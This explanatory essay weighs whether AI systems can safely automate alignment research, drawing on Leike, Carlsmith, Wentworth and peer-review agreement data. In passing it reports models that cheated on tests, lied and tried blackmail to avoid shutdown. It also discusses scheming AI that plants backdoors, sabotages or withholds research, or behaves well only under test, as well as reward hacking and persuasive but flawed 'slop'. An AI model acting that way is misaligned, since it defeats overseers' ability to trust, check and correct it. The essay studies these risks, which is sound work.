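# Whether alignment research can be safely automated: Leike, Carlsmith, Wentworth and the problem of checking AI's work

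## The plan to have AI do alignment research, and Leike's case that people can check it

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Several AI laboratories plan to have AI systems do most of this work, because they expect AI to become more capable faster than human researchers alone can make it safe. The plan depends on someone being able to tell good alignment research from bad. Experiments or proofs can settle some of the claims in this research. People can judge the others only by reading and arguing about them, perhaps with help from AI systems. Alignment researchers disagree about whether this judgement is reliable enough for the safety of the next system to depend on it.

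*When AI builds itself* reports that engineers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, because they delegate more and more of AI development to AI. In *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Anthropic's reason for automating alignment research is that safety research at human speed will fall behind if AI systems come to design their own successors. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, said in an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*) that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves while their abilities are rapidly growing.

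An automated alignment researcher is an AI system that proposes, runs and writes up alignment research with little human help. Generation means producing a piece of work, and evaluation means judging whether it is good. A task is crisp if someone can verify success, as with writing a program that must pass a set of tests. It is fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria and experts may disagree about the result, as with choosing the more promising of two research directions. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research involves many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Scalable oversight means using AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone.

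### An AI good enough to take over the research

Jan Leike was working on alignment at OpenAI when he wrote an early and detailed defence of the plan, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He had once thought alignment needed a once-and-for-all solution, but he came to think people only had to build what he called a minimal viable product, an AI system aligned and capable enough to make alignment progress faster than they could. The system would produce most of the research, and people would focus on evaluating that research. The system's most urgent task would be to make its successor more aligned than itself.

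Leike thought this would be much easier than aligning a general-purpose agent that acts in the world like a chief executive. The system could have flaws, so long as people threw out any work they could not rigorously evaluate. It would not need to know much biology or physics, have internet access, keep memory between tasks or pursue long-term goals. It could also be expensive to run, since it would not have to compete with cheaper and less careful systems. But he warned that because the research would shape the next generation of AI, it would give a misaligned system a route to power over people, so people would need to check it more closely than ordinary research.

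In 2023, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever to pursue this idea. AXRP's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the team's four-year plan to build a trustworthy, roughly human-level AI alignment researcher, then use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem.

### Why checking should be easier than producing

Automating alignment research would help people very little if evaluating the research took as much skill and time as doing it. Leike argues that evaluating work is easier than producing it in many fields, and probably in alignment research too.

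The principle also underlies recursive reward modelling, the training method he favoured. People rate an AI system's answers, and the system is trained to give answers they rate highly. Once the answers become too hard for people to rate unaided, other AI systems help, for example by pointing out flaws. As long as evaluation is easier than generation, a person with an AI assistant should keep an advantage over a system about as capable as the assistant that has to produce the work. Leike had some early evidence that this help works. In one OpenAI experiment, people found 50% more flaws with critiques written by a model than they found alone.

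Leike gives several examples of work that is easier to check than to do. For problems in the class NP, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but most computer scientists believe that finding one is in general much harder. A sport is worth watching only if the crowd can see who is ahead and few people can play as well as the players. Shoppers compare smartphones they couldn't build. Employers judge their staff in a fraction of the time the staff spend working. Leike argues that if those judgements were worthless, firms that skipped them would have outcompeted the firms that make them.

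Most of these judges get feedback from events. The football crowd has a scoreboard, and the phone's owner finds out how long the battery lasts. Leike offers dietary supplements as a counterexample among consumer products. Buyers can't test their contents without laboratory equipment, and low-quality products often flood the market. He lists as an open question how much easier evaluation is than generation without such feedback. This may be the most important question for alignment research, since nobody can safely find out whether a method controls a superintelligence by trying it.

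He has another argument, which needs no analogy. Suppose alignment research really were no easier to evaluate than to produce. Then a human who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to find the solution again for itself. Hard evaluation would therefore be bad news for human research too. That is true, but it does not make AI research checkable. Nor are the two cases quite alike, since people can lean on what they know of a colleague's motives and record, and a colleague has not usually gone through training to produce whatever reviewers rate highly. (Joe Carlsmith, whose 2025 analysis comes next, has also replied to this argument.)

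### The peer-review figures

Academic peer review is Leike's closest example to checking AI's alignment research, because a reviewer mostly has to judge a paper by reading it. He grants that research is notoriously difficult to evaluate, but he estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes 12 (four reviews of three hours each). He writes that committees still agree 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, and 94% of the time on accepting papers rated for an "oral" or "spotlight", the conference's marks of distinction. He calls this "an incredibly high agreement rate".

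The 77% figure is accurate. As programme chairs of NeurIPS 2021, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues sent 882 submissions to two separate committees without telling either about the other. The committees reached different decisions on 203 papers, or 23.0%, and agreed on the other 77.0% (*The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, 2021).

But two committees that chose papers at random would also agree fairly often, because both would reject most of them. If each accepts a fraction *a* of papers, both accept a given paper with probability *a*² and both reject it with probability (1 − *a*)². They therefore agree on *a*² + (1 − *a*)² of all papers, or 62.5% when *a* is 0.25. The table compares this baseline with the real committees' agreement, including in a smaller experiment that the conference ran in 2014.

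| Decision | Acceptance rate | Actual agreement | Agreement by chance | Share of the gap between chance and full agreement closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject, 2014 | 25% | 74.1% | 62.5% | 31% |
| Accept or reject, 2021 | 22.7% | 77.0% | 64.9% | 35% |
| Oral or spotlight, 2021 | 3.1% | 94.6% | 94.1% | 8% |

So the committees in 2021 got about a third of the way from coin-flipping to full agreement. The 94% says almost nothing. One committee picked 29 papers for an oral or spotlight and the other picked 25, and they had three in common. Agreement looks high only because neither committee chose the other 831 papers. (The programme chairs put the improvement over chance at this threshold at 3%, lower even than the 8% that their published counts give.)

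Leike treats agreement above chance as the relevant test, and the reviewers pass it on the ordinary accept-or-reject decision. A paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, against 15% for a paper that the first had rejected. Some of the disagreement was also harmless, since inconsistent decisions fell from 23% to 16% when Beygelzimer and colleagues stopped counting papers that a committee had marked as borderline. In other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or close earlier work that the other had missed. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), the later paper on the experiment, reports that about half of the accepted papers would change if the reviews were rerun.

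Leike's example supports the claim that a dozen hours of expert reading yields real information about a thousand hours of work. This makes review useful for sorting ideas, but it falls well short of what one would want from a check on whether a powerful AI system is safe, where a single missed flaw might be decisive. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong, since they can share a blind spot.

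*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures agreement about alignment research itself, or at least about proposals for it. Baig, Joren and Benton asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model, and built a benchmark from pairs of them. They estimate that human researchers agree with the benchmark's labels 77% of the time. This matches Leike's figure but indicates stronger agreement, because chance agreement on a choice between two proposals is only 50%. It somewhat overstates agreement in the field, though, because the researchers had discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the benchmark keeps only 92 pairs, filtered for judgements the researchers held with strong confidence.

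### Exceptions and objections

Leike allows exceptions to the principle that checking work is easier than producing it. For example, it is easier to write your signature than to tell whether a given squiggle is your signature. Similarly, anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a file that looks like gibberish is an encrypted picture of one.

These cases are curiosities, but an automated researcher could bring about three others that Leike names. First, an AI system that schemes, meaning that it covertly pursues a goal its developers did not intend, could plant a backdoor in a new model by controlling only the randomness used in training, and an evaluator who did not know the trick would approve the code. Second, some code might contain a trojan, so nobody dares run it before judging it. Leike thinks rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding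 a hidden flaw in it. Third, even without ill intent, optimizing any proxy metric for good research hard enough will yield research that "looks compelling but is fundamentally flawed". Leike replies only that some metrics stay useful for a while before that happens.

In an earlier discussion with critics, Leike distinguished two versions of the principle. The strong version holds that people can avoid accepting any bad alignment proposal, and he thought it unlikely to be true. His optimism rested on a weaker version, that people with AI assistance evaluate proposals better than they generate them.

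The 2022 post closes with objections from other researchers, some of which concern work that is right or wrong for reasons nobody can inspect. For example, a model might have a reliable intuition that a number is prime and write code that relies on it, without being able to give any evidence. Leike would reject the code whether or not the model was honest. He accepts that this wastes good work, but argues that alignment research can tolerate the loss. The rule is sound for claims that visibly lack support, but it gives people much less protection from claims whose support only looks adequate.

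Another objection is that alignment research is mostly ordinary machine-learning research, so an AI that could automate alignment research could also automate machine-learning research in general and set off very rapid progress in capabilities. Leike replies that somebody will automate machine-learning research anyway, and that a laboratory can then move computing power from capabilities to safety far more easily than it can persuade people to change jobs. He would also favour tasks that help alignment in particular. He thinks choosing better problems to work on could help a great deal, but says it is probably the part of the work he would least like to entrust to models whose alignment is in doubt.

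Researchers at or close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that good alignment research takes powerful goal-directed planning, so any AI capable of it is already too dangerous to run. Leike's counterexample is a theorem prover, which could speed up the mathematical side of the field and whose proofs can all be checked by a simple program. The example is good evidence that some help is safe, but proofs are about as easy to check as research gets.

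Leike argued in 2022 that nobody had convincingly shown a language model learning a different goal from the one its training rewards. If one did, he thought developers could detect the problem and retrain the model, as long as they kept evaluating what their systems did. He said it would be "flying blind" to rely on good behaviour carrying over to tasks that nobody checks.

### Leike's position in 2026

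By January 2026, when he published *Alignment is not solved*, Leike was at Anthropic and had more evidence, some of which had alarmed him. Models trained heavily with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, had cheated on software tests, lied and, in experiments, tried blackmail to avoid being shut down. Over six months of 2025, however, newer models scored much better on automated auditing, in which one AI model tries to draw bad behaviour out of another and a third judges the transcript. Leike calls this measure very imperfect but the best alignment metric available. He was more optimistic than he had ever been, though he still described aligning systems whose actions people can no longer understand as an unsolved problem.

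The plan had not changed, but he now considered the automated alignment researcher "in sight". Claude was writing almost all of his colleagues' research code, running standard experiments mostly on its own and doing most of the transcript reading. Since early 2025, it had also been good enough to pass the Anthropic alignment team's brainstorming interview. He argued that people would be able to follow what a human-level automated researcher was doing because alignment research is their own field.

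Expertise helps, but the NeurIPS reviewers had it and still missed incorrect proofs. Leike's case therefore depends heavily on the other part of his answer, which is that a lot of alignment research has a metric and so doesn't need expert judgement each time. Automated auditing is one such metric. Another is "performance gap recovered", used when a weak supervisor trains a stronger model. It measures the share of the gap between the supervisor's performance and the stronger model's full ability that the training closes. Where a metric exists, an automated researcher can try one method after another and keep what works. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents do this for ten kinds of misbehaviour in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*.

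Somebody still has to decide what to measure. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) classes the design of benchmarks and metrics with conceptual research, which relies on theory and judgement, and says it is often the hardest part of empirical work. If he is right, progress on the measurable problems depends on earlier, fuzzy decisions, and a poor one would not show up in the score.

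Leike's team aimed its scalable oversight research at hard fuzzy tasks for a good part of 2025 and did not make much progress. He did not really know why, but his best guess was that extra reasoning does not help on the fuzzy tasks for which the team had reliable labels, so methods built on reasoning had nothing to improve. He calls automated alignment research itself a hard fuzzy task, but doubts that this blocks the plan. Researchers could write a scoring guide, let the AI optimise against it and refine it until it became hard to cheat. They could also train models on examples of good research taste, or have models try many ideas, filter the findings and replicate the interesting ones repeatedly.

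Leike also says that decisions that call for taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's time. But time is a poor measure of how much these decisions matter. Choosing which problem to work on takes an afternoon, and a bad choice can waste a year. In 2022 Leike himself said that this choice offered great leverage and was the one he would least like to hand over.

Leike later gave the difficulty more weight. In a reply to the alignment researcher Jacob Pfau under the January post, he called performance on fuzzy tasks one of the plan's biggest weak points. In a post on X about Anthropic's automated researchers, he wrote that "most alignment research is not very crisp and requires research taste when evaluating". He said this was why Anthropic had the systems work on scalable oversight, since progress there would let them take on fuzzier problems, where people can give only weak supervision.

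## Carlsmith's case: some alignment research can be tested and some cannot

Leike's principle that checking is easier than producing covers alignment research as a whole. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), Carlsmith asked which parts people can check, and how. He thinks there is "a real shot" at automating the research safely, because experiments can test some parts of it, and he proposes using those parts to help with the rest.

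Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, was a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) when he wrote the essay. In November 2025 he announced that he was moving to Anthropic. According to the research group Forethought, he works there on Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave. He has acknowledged that holding shares in the company gives him a conflict of interest, though he made this argument before he took the job.

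### Why build an AI researcher first

Carlsmith uses "alignment MVP" to mean an AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He used to ask how hard it would be for people alone to work out how to align a superintelligence, but he now considers that the wrong question. If people could do that, he argues, they could also build an alignment MVP, because an aligned superintelligence would count as one and a weaker system should be no harder to make safe. They could then use the MVP to help align a superintelligence. People might also be able to build an MVP even if they couldn't align a superintelligence on their own, so this route works wherever the human-only route does, and perhaps in other cases too. He also expects it to be faster.

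This makes the MVP a sensible target, but it doesn't show that anyone can build one. If building one is nearly as hard as aligning a superintelligence, doing it first gains little. Carlsmith doubts that it is that hard, because he expects superintelligent systems to bring additional problems, such as a greater ability to spoil the tests that people run on them.

An MVP does not have to work unsupervised. People could review its research as it came out and step in only when they found a problem. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, worried on the forum LessWrong that this definition was slippery, and that Carlsmith might be moving hard work back and forth between the periods before and after the MVP. Carlsmith replied that his analysis would hardly change if readers instead assumed an AI that was ready to take over the research completely and could make and follow long-term plans.

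Carlsmith sorts the ways automated alignment research could fail into problems of evaluation, scheming and resources. Evaluation fails if people can't tell well enough whether the AI's work is good. The AI might play to its reviewers' biases (sycophancy), cheat to get a high score (reward hacking), or produce work that reviewers have no idea how to judge. A scheming AI might sabotage its research or withhold its best ideas. The resource problems are more ordinary. Alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to rate more of it, and a laboratory might also assign too little computing power or start too late. Carlsmith has no clever answer to these problems, and says they worry him more directly than the possibility that alignment research is too hard to automate in principle. Most of his essay is still about evaluation, and he begins by assuming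 that the AI is not scheming.

### Judging the work and judging its source

A reviewer can examine the work itself, which Carlsmith calls output-focused evaluation, or judge how far to trust whatever produced it, which he calls process-focused evaluation. For example, someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow the physics, or look into the authors' reputations and how the book was reviewed.

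Most judgements rely partly on the answer itself and partly on what we know about its source. Carlsmith imagines a detective whose suspect, Bob, gives a detailed account of what he was doing on the night of a murder. The detective believes Bob, partly because the story is consistent and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent one that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could easily invent it, so the story would be much weaker evidence. Very few checks work equally well regardless of who supplies the answer. Checking the factors of a number comes close, because anyone can multiply them and see whether they give the right product.

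Carlsmith uses this distinction to answer Leike's argument that difficulty evaluating research would be a problem for human research too. Reviewers of human work can usually draw on process-focused evidence that a colleague was trying to do good work. They have less of this evidence about an AI system, so they have to catch more problems by reading the work itself.

Researchers can check AI research partly by gathering evidence about the AI's habits and motives. But human alignment research is not a reassuring standard of comparison. Carlsmith cites a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment, that people had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano. Both men were honest, but people still could not work out who was right.

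Researchers can strengthen both kinds of evaluation. To judge the work, they can use scalable oversight, such as having AI systems split a paper into smaller questions, or argue opposite sides while a person decides who is right. Carlsmith is unsure how hard a task this can handle. He doubts that a huge team of casual online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, however finely someone divided the task. An alignment MVP is an easier case, because its reviewers would be experts judging work at about their own level. To judge the AI that produced the work, researchers can study how it behaves across many situations, or use transparency tools to get evidence about its reasoning and motives.

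### Three ways that fields judge work

Reviewers need more of this help in some fields than in others. In what Carlsmith calls "number go up" fields, success means improving a precise measurement, such as how well a language model predicts text. Some alignment work is like this, such as lowering the rate at which a model hacks its rewards.

Normal science involves vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means. Experts still tend to reach agreement, because their ideas have to fit a growing body of data and because people are fairly good at checking mathematics. Carlsmith puts physics, biology and empirical alignment research in this category. One of his examples is the finding by Betley and colleagues (2025) that language models become notably misaligned after further training on insecure code. Researchers may disagree about why this happens,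 but they can repeat the training, change the data and see whose explanation predicts the result. He thinks alignment researchers are better placed than biologists, since they can inspect and alter every part of a model and their experiments run at computer speed.

Conceptual research is research for which experiments and formal methods offer little help when the work has to be judged. People evaluate it by thinking and arguing, and no result settles the matter. Carlsmith's standard examples are philosophy and futurism, and he considers their record of reaching agreement much weaker than that of fields with experiments or formal methods. An example from alignment is Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal to supervise AI systems by having them debate each other. No AI could then argue well enough for a serious test, so readers had to judge the proposal by reasoning. Researchers can now run such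 debates, so Carlsmith would count the same proposal as empirical if someone made it today.

The label therefore describes how people can check a piece of research, not how much thought went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual breakthrough, but it is not conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense, because other physicists could check the mathematics and astronomers could compare its predictions, such as those about Mercury's orbit, with observations. An AI could likewise have a very original idea that people could check fairly easily.

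Mathematics does not always make alignment research checkable either. A computer can verify a theorem about a formal definition of agency, but not whether the definition captures what people mean by agency. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) calls this kind of judgement and the choice of research directions the main bottleneck in the field. He wrote in March that AI could help brainstorm formal definitions but could not yet replace people in judging them, and he did not expect this to change within 18 months.

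John Wentworth objected on LessWrong that normal science also depends heavily on conceptual judgement. He had looked up how fast the brain reabsorbs certain neurotransmitters and found conflicting figures of about 1 and 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would only confirm both numbers. He thought one experiment rested on a false assumption and did not measure what it was meant to, but seeing that required conceptual judgement. Carlsmith replied that having that idea takes conceptual skill, but once an AI suggests it, people can probably test it.

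Wentworth answered that he could usually verify a gap that an AI pointed out, but not an AI's assurance that there were no gaps. This seriously limits empirical research too, since an experiment can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Carlsmith argued that the difficulty looks much the same in other sciences and in capabilities research, and Wentworth roughly agreed.

### Capabilities research has revenue to go by

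Carlsmith takes some comfort from such shared problems. Sycophancy and reward hacking also get in the way of designing better AI or curing cancer, so companies have strong commercial reasons to overcome them. But he warns that while a team can rerun a capabilities experiment ruined by reward hacking, a flaw in the argument that a powerful system is safe may allow no second attempt. Companies might also turn to biology late, and solve its evaluation problems only when little time remains for alignment.

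Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, argued in a comment on the essay that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on automating alignment. Dai reasoned that capabilities research ultimately has objective measures of success, such as revenue from AI and later the world's output of chips and electricity, while alignment research has only human judgement, which may be faulty. Carlsmith replied that he basically agreed and thought Dai's conclusion very possible. He was very worried that the least cautious developers would push ahead too early.

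The contrast between capabilities and alignment research holds for the outcome that matters most, because nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would seize power if it could. But it is too strong for the research leading up to that point. Revenue is a slow and crude guide to which of two training methods is better, so laboratories mostly rely on narrower tests, and alignment researchers have narrower tests too. However, alignment researchers have no reliable way to discover later that a test misled them. A misleading capabilities benchmark eventually leads to a product that disappoints customers, while a misleading alignment benchmark might go unnoticed until it was too late to act.

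Byrnes used a similar point to question what Carlsmith found reassuring. In his example, an owner gives an AI $100,000 and promises to reward it if it makes $1 billion and a year of checks finds no lawbreaking. The owner doesn't need to be good at judging the AI's plans. If companies can automate much of the economy this way, they have less reason to learn how to judge work that must be judged before its results are known. Carlsmith's essay anticipates part of this objection, noting that such delayed rewards provide training data slowly and in small amounts. Byrnes was not persuaded, since people reached the moon without having practised on earlier moon landings.

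### Using testable research to reach the rest

Carlsmith proposes that developers automate empirical alignment research first. The automated researchers would then run huge numbers of experiments on evaluation methods, including scalable oversight, transparency tools and the study of how AI behaviour carries over from one task to another. With better methods, people could judge conceptual research well enough to automate it too. In a talk at Anthropic in April 2025, he suggested that the work needed to automate conceptual research may not be mainly conceptual.

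He describes several experiments of this kind. In one, developers keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data. Physicists who don't know string theory well then try to reproduce the results with the model's help. If they succeed, the oversight method has let them get good work from an AI in a field they couldn't judge alone.

In another, researchers deliberately write philosophical arguments with subtle mistakes. They find people who miss the mistakes unaided and test whether AI assistance helps them find more. Carlsmith also suggests testing forecasts with models trained only on data from before a certain date, or building a simulated society and asking people and AI systems to predict what will happen in it.

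Researchers can also test for evidence that an AI will be reliable on work that nobody can check. Suppose people can check answers to physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not at level 3. They can train an AI on level 1 and see how well it does on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that an AI trained on levels 1 and 2 will also do well on level 3.

All these tests require experimenters to know the answers already, which limits what the tests can show about conceptual alignment research. String theorists can check much of their work mathematically, so string theory is not conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense. Tests with planted mistakes cover only mistakes that somebody knew how to plant. A reader on LessWrong pointed out that in the test of increasing difficulty, the AI might learn to produce work that looks good to people instead of work that is good. The two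 are hard to tell apart on levels 1 and 2, where people judge well, and the difference may appear only on level 3. Researchers could partly address this by using weaker reviewers on level 2 and comparing their verdicts with the known answers, but the hardest conceptual questions have no known answers.

### Whether the plan is circular

An alignment MVP must by definition be able to do conceptual research. If building one took a great deal of conceptual research, and people needed AI to do that research, they would already need an MVP to build one. Carlsmith replies that it may not take so much, just as developers don't have to do a lot of physics to create an AI that can automate physics. He is "cautiously optimistic" that an MVP requires no major conceptual advance that experiments cannot test, though he does not rule out needing one.

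This answers the objection that building the AI is circular, but not the objection that checking it is. Experiments can expose an AI that does bad physics, but not one that writes unsound arguments about dangers nobody has yet met. The plan is therefore weakest where it has to evaluate conceptual alignment research using methods that worked on questions with known answers.

Carlsmith concedes part of this. He says the experiments are harder to run in the fields closest to conceptual alignment research, where experts agree less. Even so, he says, analytic philosophers agree reasonably well on what counts as a good argument. He also accepts that an MVP's safety case (the argument from all the evidence that the MVP is safe to use) is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many different results into one estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues think the plan could go catastrophically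 wrong in this kind of assessment, even if no AI is scheming.

The best support for this step comes from Carlsmith's later essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, where he points out that claims about the safety of a new system have true answers, but people can't get them in time. Researchers can look at similar claims whose answers are now known, such as old forecasts or safety cases for less dangerous systems. This would be more relevant evidence than success in string theory, though people would still have to extrapolate from low stakes to high ones.

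Philosophy, and ethics especially, may be even harder to check, because no event shows who was right. Carlsmith's main example of why this matters is manipulation. People have no developed account of which ways of influencing someone are manipulative, and the AI systems that help with alignment research may be able to influence the people who check it.

### If the AI might be scheming

Scheming makes every part of this harder. A manager who suspects an employee of trying to ruin the company has to check the employee's work more strictly than one who thinks the employee only wants a good performance review. The good record of physics and biology is also less reassuring, because reviewers in those fields generally haven't faced much deliberate sabotage. An AI might withhold good research that it could do, and even perfect review wouldn't solve that problem. It might also behave well in the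 tests that people use to decide how far to trust it.

In April 2025 Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that existing models were scheming. He found it plausible that the first AI systems able to match top alignment researchers would not be schemers either, at least if they arrived soon and resembled existing models. If they were schemers, developers might detect and prevent the scheming. As a last resort, developers might try to get safe research out of systems they distrusted. He calls this option scary and would want it to be temporary. He is more hopeful that it would work for empirical research, since people can check that work more strictly. So developers would probably have to rule out scheming before they could rely on AI for the conceptual part of his plan.

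### Why slowing down still matters

Even a trustworthy alignment MVP would need time to do its research, and Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rush the work while AI capabilities were growing explosively. He therefore wants developers and governments to be able to slow that growth.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith roughly estimates that another year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. This is his estimate even if safe superintelligence would end both human death, which now takes about 0.75% of people each year, and the risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, which he assumes is 0.1% a year. He expects a reduction of that size to be easy for at least the first few years, provided that everyone complies and the delay has no serious side effects.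 He is much less confident about real agreements between countries.

His later essays otherwise keep to the 2025 argument. In the essay on philosophy, he repeats the plan to use empirical research to improve the evaluation of conceptual research. In the essay on restraint, he rejects the view that safety researchers should give up nearly all technical work to campaign for a slowdown, and says the extra time would mainly be for alignment research, including automated research.

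## The case that the research will look right and be wrong

An AI system that is not scheming can still produce bad alignment research that people believe. John Wentworth, the alignment researcher who challenged Carlsmith's account of normal science, considers this the most likely way for AI to end in disaster. He argued this in January 2025 in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, a critique of work on preventing catastrophes from AI systems that may be deceptive.

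### Slop, and a laboratory that believes it

In Wentworth's simplified picture, the first AI systems able to transform research are about as capable as people, and superintelligence comes later. He thinks most of the danger comes from superintelligence. The early systems matter because people will rely on them to work out how to align superintelligence, and those systems may fail without anyone noticing.

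In the story he considers most typical, a laboratory finds that its new AI greatly speeds up research, and its alignment team sets the AI to work on aligning superintelligence. Without intending to deceive, the AI produces slop, meaning output that looks sound at first glance but isn't. The team can't test the proposed solution on a superintelligence, because a failed test could kill everyone. It also has little feel for the problem, since it has only worked with weaker systems. The team approves the solution, the laboratory lets the AI improve itself, and nobody discovers the mistake until it is too late.

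Wentworth expects the obvious precautions to fail in similar ways. If the researchers asked the AI to attack its own proposal or prove that it will work, they would get arguments that sound good but have fatal gaps, because arguments that convince those particular researchers come "earlier in a search order" than a real solution. An AI that tries one argument after another until the reviewers are satisfied will probably reach a convincing wrong one first. Establishing that the AI is not scheming would not make its research correct either.

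In some of his other versions, the problem lies more with the laboratory than with the AI. Its leaders might want the alignment team mainly for show, or a large organisation might simplify a good solution when implementing it, so that it no longer works. Better checking of the research would not prevent either.

A reader asked whether people would learn how far to trust an AI by watching it solve long-standing puzzles in physics or biology. Wentworth replied that the same AI would produce real breakthroughs where people can check the answers and slop where they can't. Training rewards whatever evaluators score highly, and in fields that are hard to check, evaluators have predictable biases that an AI can learn to satisfy. If Wentworth is right, success on checkable problems would be poor evidence for the step Carlsmith's plan most depends on.

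Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research and is a main proponent of the work Wentworth was criticising, called the post a reasonable account of that work's main limitations. But he wasn't convinced that the work should get less than about 20% of all safety research, because stopping early AI systems from escaping or sabotaging research seemed clearly worthwhile. That is a good reason to guard against scheming, but it doesn't rebut the argument about slop. Shlegeris also wanted separate work on getting useful research out of AI systems that are not scheming.

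Wentworth does not dismiss scheming either, and finds 2% to 20% a sensible estimate of the chance that early AI schemes successfully. About eight months later, he wrote that the two of them had found their real disagreement, over how likely early scheming is and how hard it would be to fix, but had never argued it out.

### How good reviewers can approve mostly bad research

An invented example shows how much the search order could matter. Suppose one alignment proposal in 1,000 is right, and reviewers pass 95% of the right ones and 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 proposals, they would pass 95 of the 100 right ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 wrong ones. Only about 4.5% of the approved proposals would be right, even though the reviewers rarely misjudge one.

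The result depends heavily on how many proposals are right before review. If one in ten were, 84% of the approved proposals would be right. In the original example, a second review with the same error rates would raise that share from 4.5% to 69%, but only if the two groups made their mistakes independently. If both groups fall for the same arguments, the second review adds almost nothing.

The 2% is also likely to rise, because training an AI to satisfy reviewers teaches it to write the kinds of wrong proposals they pass. If reviewers passed 20% of the wrong proposals, fewer than one in 200 approved proposals would be right.

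### The 2022 exchange on selection

Wentworth had described this effect of training nearly three years earlier, in the discussion of Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). He argued that selecting proposals that look promising to a reviewer automatically rewards proposals that fool the reviewer, and that evaluation then loses its advantage over generation.

Paul Christiano replied that the size of the problem depends on the field. He said that people recognise good work far more easily than they produce it in mathematics, physics and computer science, but may not in fields that rest on complicated judgements. He placed alignment somewhere between the two. Wentworth answered that the fields where good work is easy to recognise define what they study precisely, and alignment does not. Christiano thought that good definitions were also easier to recognise than to find.

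Wentworth then made a counting argument. Of all possible ten-page documents, some would look to a reviewer like good alignment proposals, and only some of those would be good. Being good is an additional, complicated requirement, so he expected exponentially fewer documents to meet it. Another participant gave a hypothetical example in which 2²⁰⁰ documents look good and 2¹⁰⁰ of those are good. An AI that picks at random among the documents that look good would then have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of picking a good one.

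Christiano objected that the same count applies to human authors and that it ignores the reviewers' skill, which he thought was decisive. He is right that we can't tell from the number of bad documents which document an author will write. But Wentworth's reason for treating AI authors differently was that people know something about how they reached their conclusions and can show others their reasoning. An AI may think so differently that faking a line of reasoning people can follow would be easier for it than actually following one. Counting alone therefore proves little, but the worry is serious for an AI whose training has pushed it to seek reviewers' approval.

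They also differed over what longer reviews would achieve. Christiano agreed that fooling people is easier than doing good work in a short evaluation. He expected good work to become the easier option quite quickly in a long evaluation with well-informed critics looking for flaws. Another participant doubted that anyone would know when to stop looking for hidden flaws and run the system.

In the discussion where he called the strong version of his principle unlikely to be true, Leike agreed with Wentworth that people would eventually find it very hard to tell good proposals from ones that only look good. But he pointed out that rejecting wrong proposals matters much more than accepting right ones, because a laboratory can use more computing power to replace the good ones it throws away. In the invented example, if stricter reviewers passed only 20% of the right proposals and 0.01% of the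 wrong ones, two-thirds of what they approved would be right. Being stricter works well when reviewers can see that an argument is doubtful, but it helps much less when a wrong argument looks as good to them as a right one.

### Flaws that buyers and reviewers miss

Wentworth also disputes Leike's analogy with NP problems. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), he objects that solutions to these problems are easy to check by definition, so the analogy doesn't show that checking is easier than producing in general. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, or eventually stops running. Anyone can write one, but no method can determine for every program whether it halts.

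Christiano replied that he would send back any program if he couldn't tell whether it would halt. He also argued that even when a flaw is hard to find, people can usually confirm it once someone points it out, and AI assistants could point flaws out. Wentworth said that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one meant a death sentence, he said, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that threat either.

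They then argued about whether flaws exist that people can't recognise even with help. Christiano had looked at results from a contest for programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could see the trick fairly quickly once someone explained it. Wentworth thought the lack of counterexamples was weak evidence, since people would tend not to notice them. Programs are also a favourable case for Christiano, because someone can settle a dispute about a security hole by attacking the system, which nobody can safely do with a superintelligence.

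Wentworth's example of an air conditioner bears on Leike's example of shoppers judging products they couldn't build. A portable air conditioner with one hose blows hot air out of the room, and warm air leaks in to replace it. Wentworth argued that adding a second hose to a $300 to $500 machine would cost at most $20 and greatly improve it, and that buyers put up with one hose because they don't recognise the flaw.

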